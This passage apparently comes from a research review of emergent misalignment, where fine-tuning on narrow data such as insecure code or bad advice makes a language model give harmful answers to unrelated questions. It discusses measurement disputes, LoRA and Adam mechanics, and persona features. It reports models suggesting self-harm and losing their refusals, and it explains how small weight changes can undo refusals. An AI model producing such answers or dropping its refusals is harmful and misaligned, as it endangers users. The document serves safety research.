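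### Disputes over measurement

The usual test for emergent misalignment asks a model eight open-ended questions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers using different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

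Llama-3.1-8B also gave some misaligned answers after fine-tuning on odd but harmless data, 5.88% of the time with unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% with scatological themes. A misalignment rate of a few percent may therefore mean only that the training data was unusual. The best-known open model trained on insecure code, a version of Qwen-Coder-32B, has a rate of 6%, but the comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ.

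The referees raised similar concerns about Betley and colleagues' paper. On a second set of questions, chosen in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of about 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on those questions, and that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. A model that tells a user to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that emergent misalignment exists, but it is less helpful for comparing optimizers, where the difference between 4% and 8% could be the whole result.

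Three of the critics who wrote the position paper also worked on the study by Domingues and colleagues, which addresses several of the paper's objections. The study used two judges from different companies and 15 combinations of scoring thresholds. Changing the thresholds barely altered the ranking of the models or the size of their shifts. The shifts were also not simply a loss of capability. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, the models trained on bad answers lost an average of 1.4 percentage points, while the controls gained 0.1.

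The eight standard questions can also miss real changes. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0% on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates usually differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

Rao and colleagues had found the effect sensitive to answer length, and they also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Earlier work had found that a small LoRA adapter changed direction sharply as misalignment appeared. They saw one such change at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur when they misaligned the model again. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but they don't claim that it is absent.

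### Refusals that depend on the first few words

If refusals depend mostly on how a reply begins, as Qi and colleagues (2024) argue, a small change to the model could have a large effect on its behaviour. Suppose a chat model opens with a refusal 99% of the time but always continues once it has begun to comply. Raising the log-odds of a compliant opening by 4.6 would make it comply half the time. If the model instead had a 50% chance of returning to a refusal at each of the next ten sentences, the same increase would lead it to finish a harmful answer only about once in 2,000 attempts.

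This account explains why a short move in the right direction can undo refusals, while the account based on step size helps explain why five steps with Adam are enough to make that move.

Loss of refusals doesn't explain emergent misalignment nearly as well. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. One of the *Nature* referees thought that losing refusals led to emergent misalignment, because earlier work had shown that a single direction inside a model controls refusal. Betley and colleagues replied that models they had trained to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the insecure-code models. They also found misalignment in base models, which had no safety training to lose.

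The two can still occur together. Rao and colleagues saw no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, but the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on bad answers gave more dangerous content when asked for it.

### Traits the model already has

A model learns from its pretraining text how malicious, sarcastic and reckless people write. Fine-tuning may make it draw on these patterns more, which would need a much smaller change than learning to misbehave from scratch.

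The OpenAI researchers looked for such traits with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognizable kind of text. According to the *Peer Review File*, the feature that most influenced emergent misalignment was for toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. The next four all concerned sarcasm, satire or deliberately bad advice. Strengthening or weakening these features made the model more or less misaligned, which is better evidence of their influence than a correlation.

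Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed how small the change to the weights can be. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on one matrix in one of the 48 layers of Qwen-14B. At this rank, A is a single row and B a single column, so the layer computes

W₀x + s (A·x) B

where s is the scaling constant. Because A·x is a single number, the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector, B, to the layer's output. This was enough to produce misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on reckless sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after risky financial advice. The adapter has about 19,000 parameters in a model of over 14 billion, so broad misbehaviour doesn't require Adam to move billions of parameters.

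Producing the misbehaviour with a single direction did require large steps, and Turner and colleagues had to raise both the learning rate and the scaling constant. In a replication, Rao and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a scaling constant of 256. On the first step, each entry of B moves by 2 × 10⁻⁵, which has the same effect as a move of about 0.005 without scaling. The scaling constant multiplies both B's gradient and B's effect on the output, so with SGD it would count twice. Adam cancels the constant in the gradient, so it counts only once. A single direction can explain why the misbehaviour is so broad, but how soon it appears still depends on the size of the steps.

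Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that every misaligned model has moved in the same direction or adopted the same evil persona. They took a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice and removed a chosen direction from its internal activity:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own direction | 1.30% |
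| The direction from a model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

If both models had moved in the same direction, removing either version of it should have helped. The directions did agree closely when the training data had a similar format. The cosine similarity was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Format also affected the amount of misalignment. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced it by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same.

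An alternative explanation is that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. For models that were simply told to be evil, the correlation in a similar test was only −0.08.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

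An explanation based on similarity fits well with the kernel formula of Malladi and colleagues. That formula also has a version for SGD, so this kind of spread doesn't depend on equal-sized steps, although Adam could change which prompts count as similar.

### Whether LoRA's limits cause the breadth

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA is partly responsible for the misalignment. A small adapter has little room to learn a specialized skill such as writing insecure code, so amplifying a persona that would write such code may be easier. On this view, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks. It should be low at very low ranks, where the adapter can learn little, and at high ranks, where LoRA behaves more like full fine-tuning.

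The researchers tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three random seeds for each. Average misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50. But the rates were only around 2%, two questions accounted for most of the effect, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Because of memory limits, they also stored the model in 4-bit precision for ranks above 192, so those runs differed from the others in precision as well as rank.

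Rank can also change the effective size of Adam's steps. For a single input, the first step changes each of the layer's outputs by

learning rate × s × (|(Ax)₁| + … + |(Ax)ᵣ|)

The sum has r terms of similar size, so it grows in proportion to the rank. Ordinary LoRA cancels this growth by setting s to a constant divided by r. In the runs of Domingues and colleagues, s is a constant divided by √r, so the change grows with √r and is 16 times larger at rank 512 than at rank 2. A test of LoRA's limits therefore has to control for step size. Otherwise, a peak at intermediate ranks could have more than one cause.

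Other results count more directly against the proposal. Turner and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen-14B, without LoRA, and got misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after one epoch. Their rank-1 adapters also produced far more misalignment than FAR.AI found at any rank, although the proposal predicts little misalignment at very low ranks. The datasets were different, so LoRA's limits may still play some part with insecure code, but they aren't necessary for emergent misalignment.

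### A test that would separate the accounts

Larger steps should bring misalignment sooner whichever of these accounts is right. Comparing an AdamW-trained model with an SGD-trained model that has learned the same examples equally well could help distinguish them. The two models should be about equally misaligned on unrelated questions if broad misalignment comes from the data and traits the model already had, but the AdamW model should be more misaligned if it comes from Adam's equal-sized moves. SGD would need its own learning rate, but the comparison should be feasible because SGD can match Adam on some fine-tuning tasks.

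*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for the first prediction. In most of its experiments, misalignment rose as the loss on the training examples fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. But a schedule scales every parameter's step by the same factor, so it doesn't change the steps' relative sizes, which are the main difference between Adam and SGD.

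Researchers could also take a model trained with AdamW, restore the original values of the parameters that had the smallest gradients, and train only the others until the model fits the examples as well as before. If the model misbehaves on unrelated questions because Adam amplifies small gradients, much of that misbehaviour should disappear. If the cause is a trait that the large gradients also strengthen, most of it should remain.
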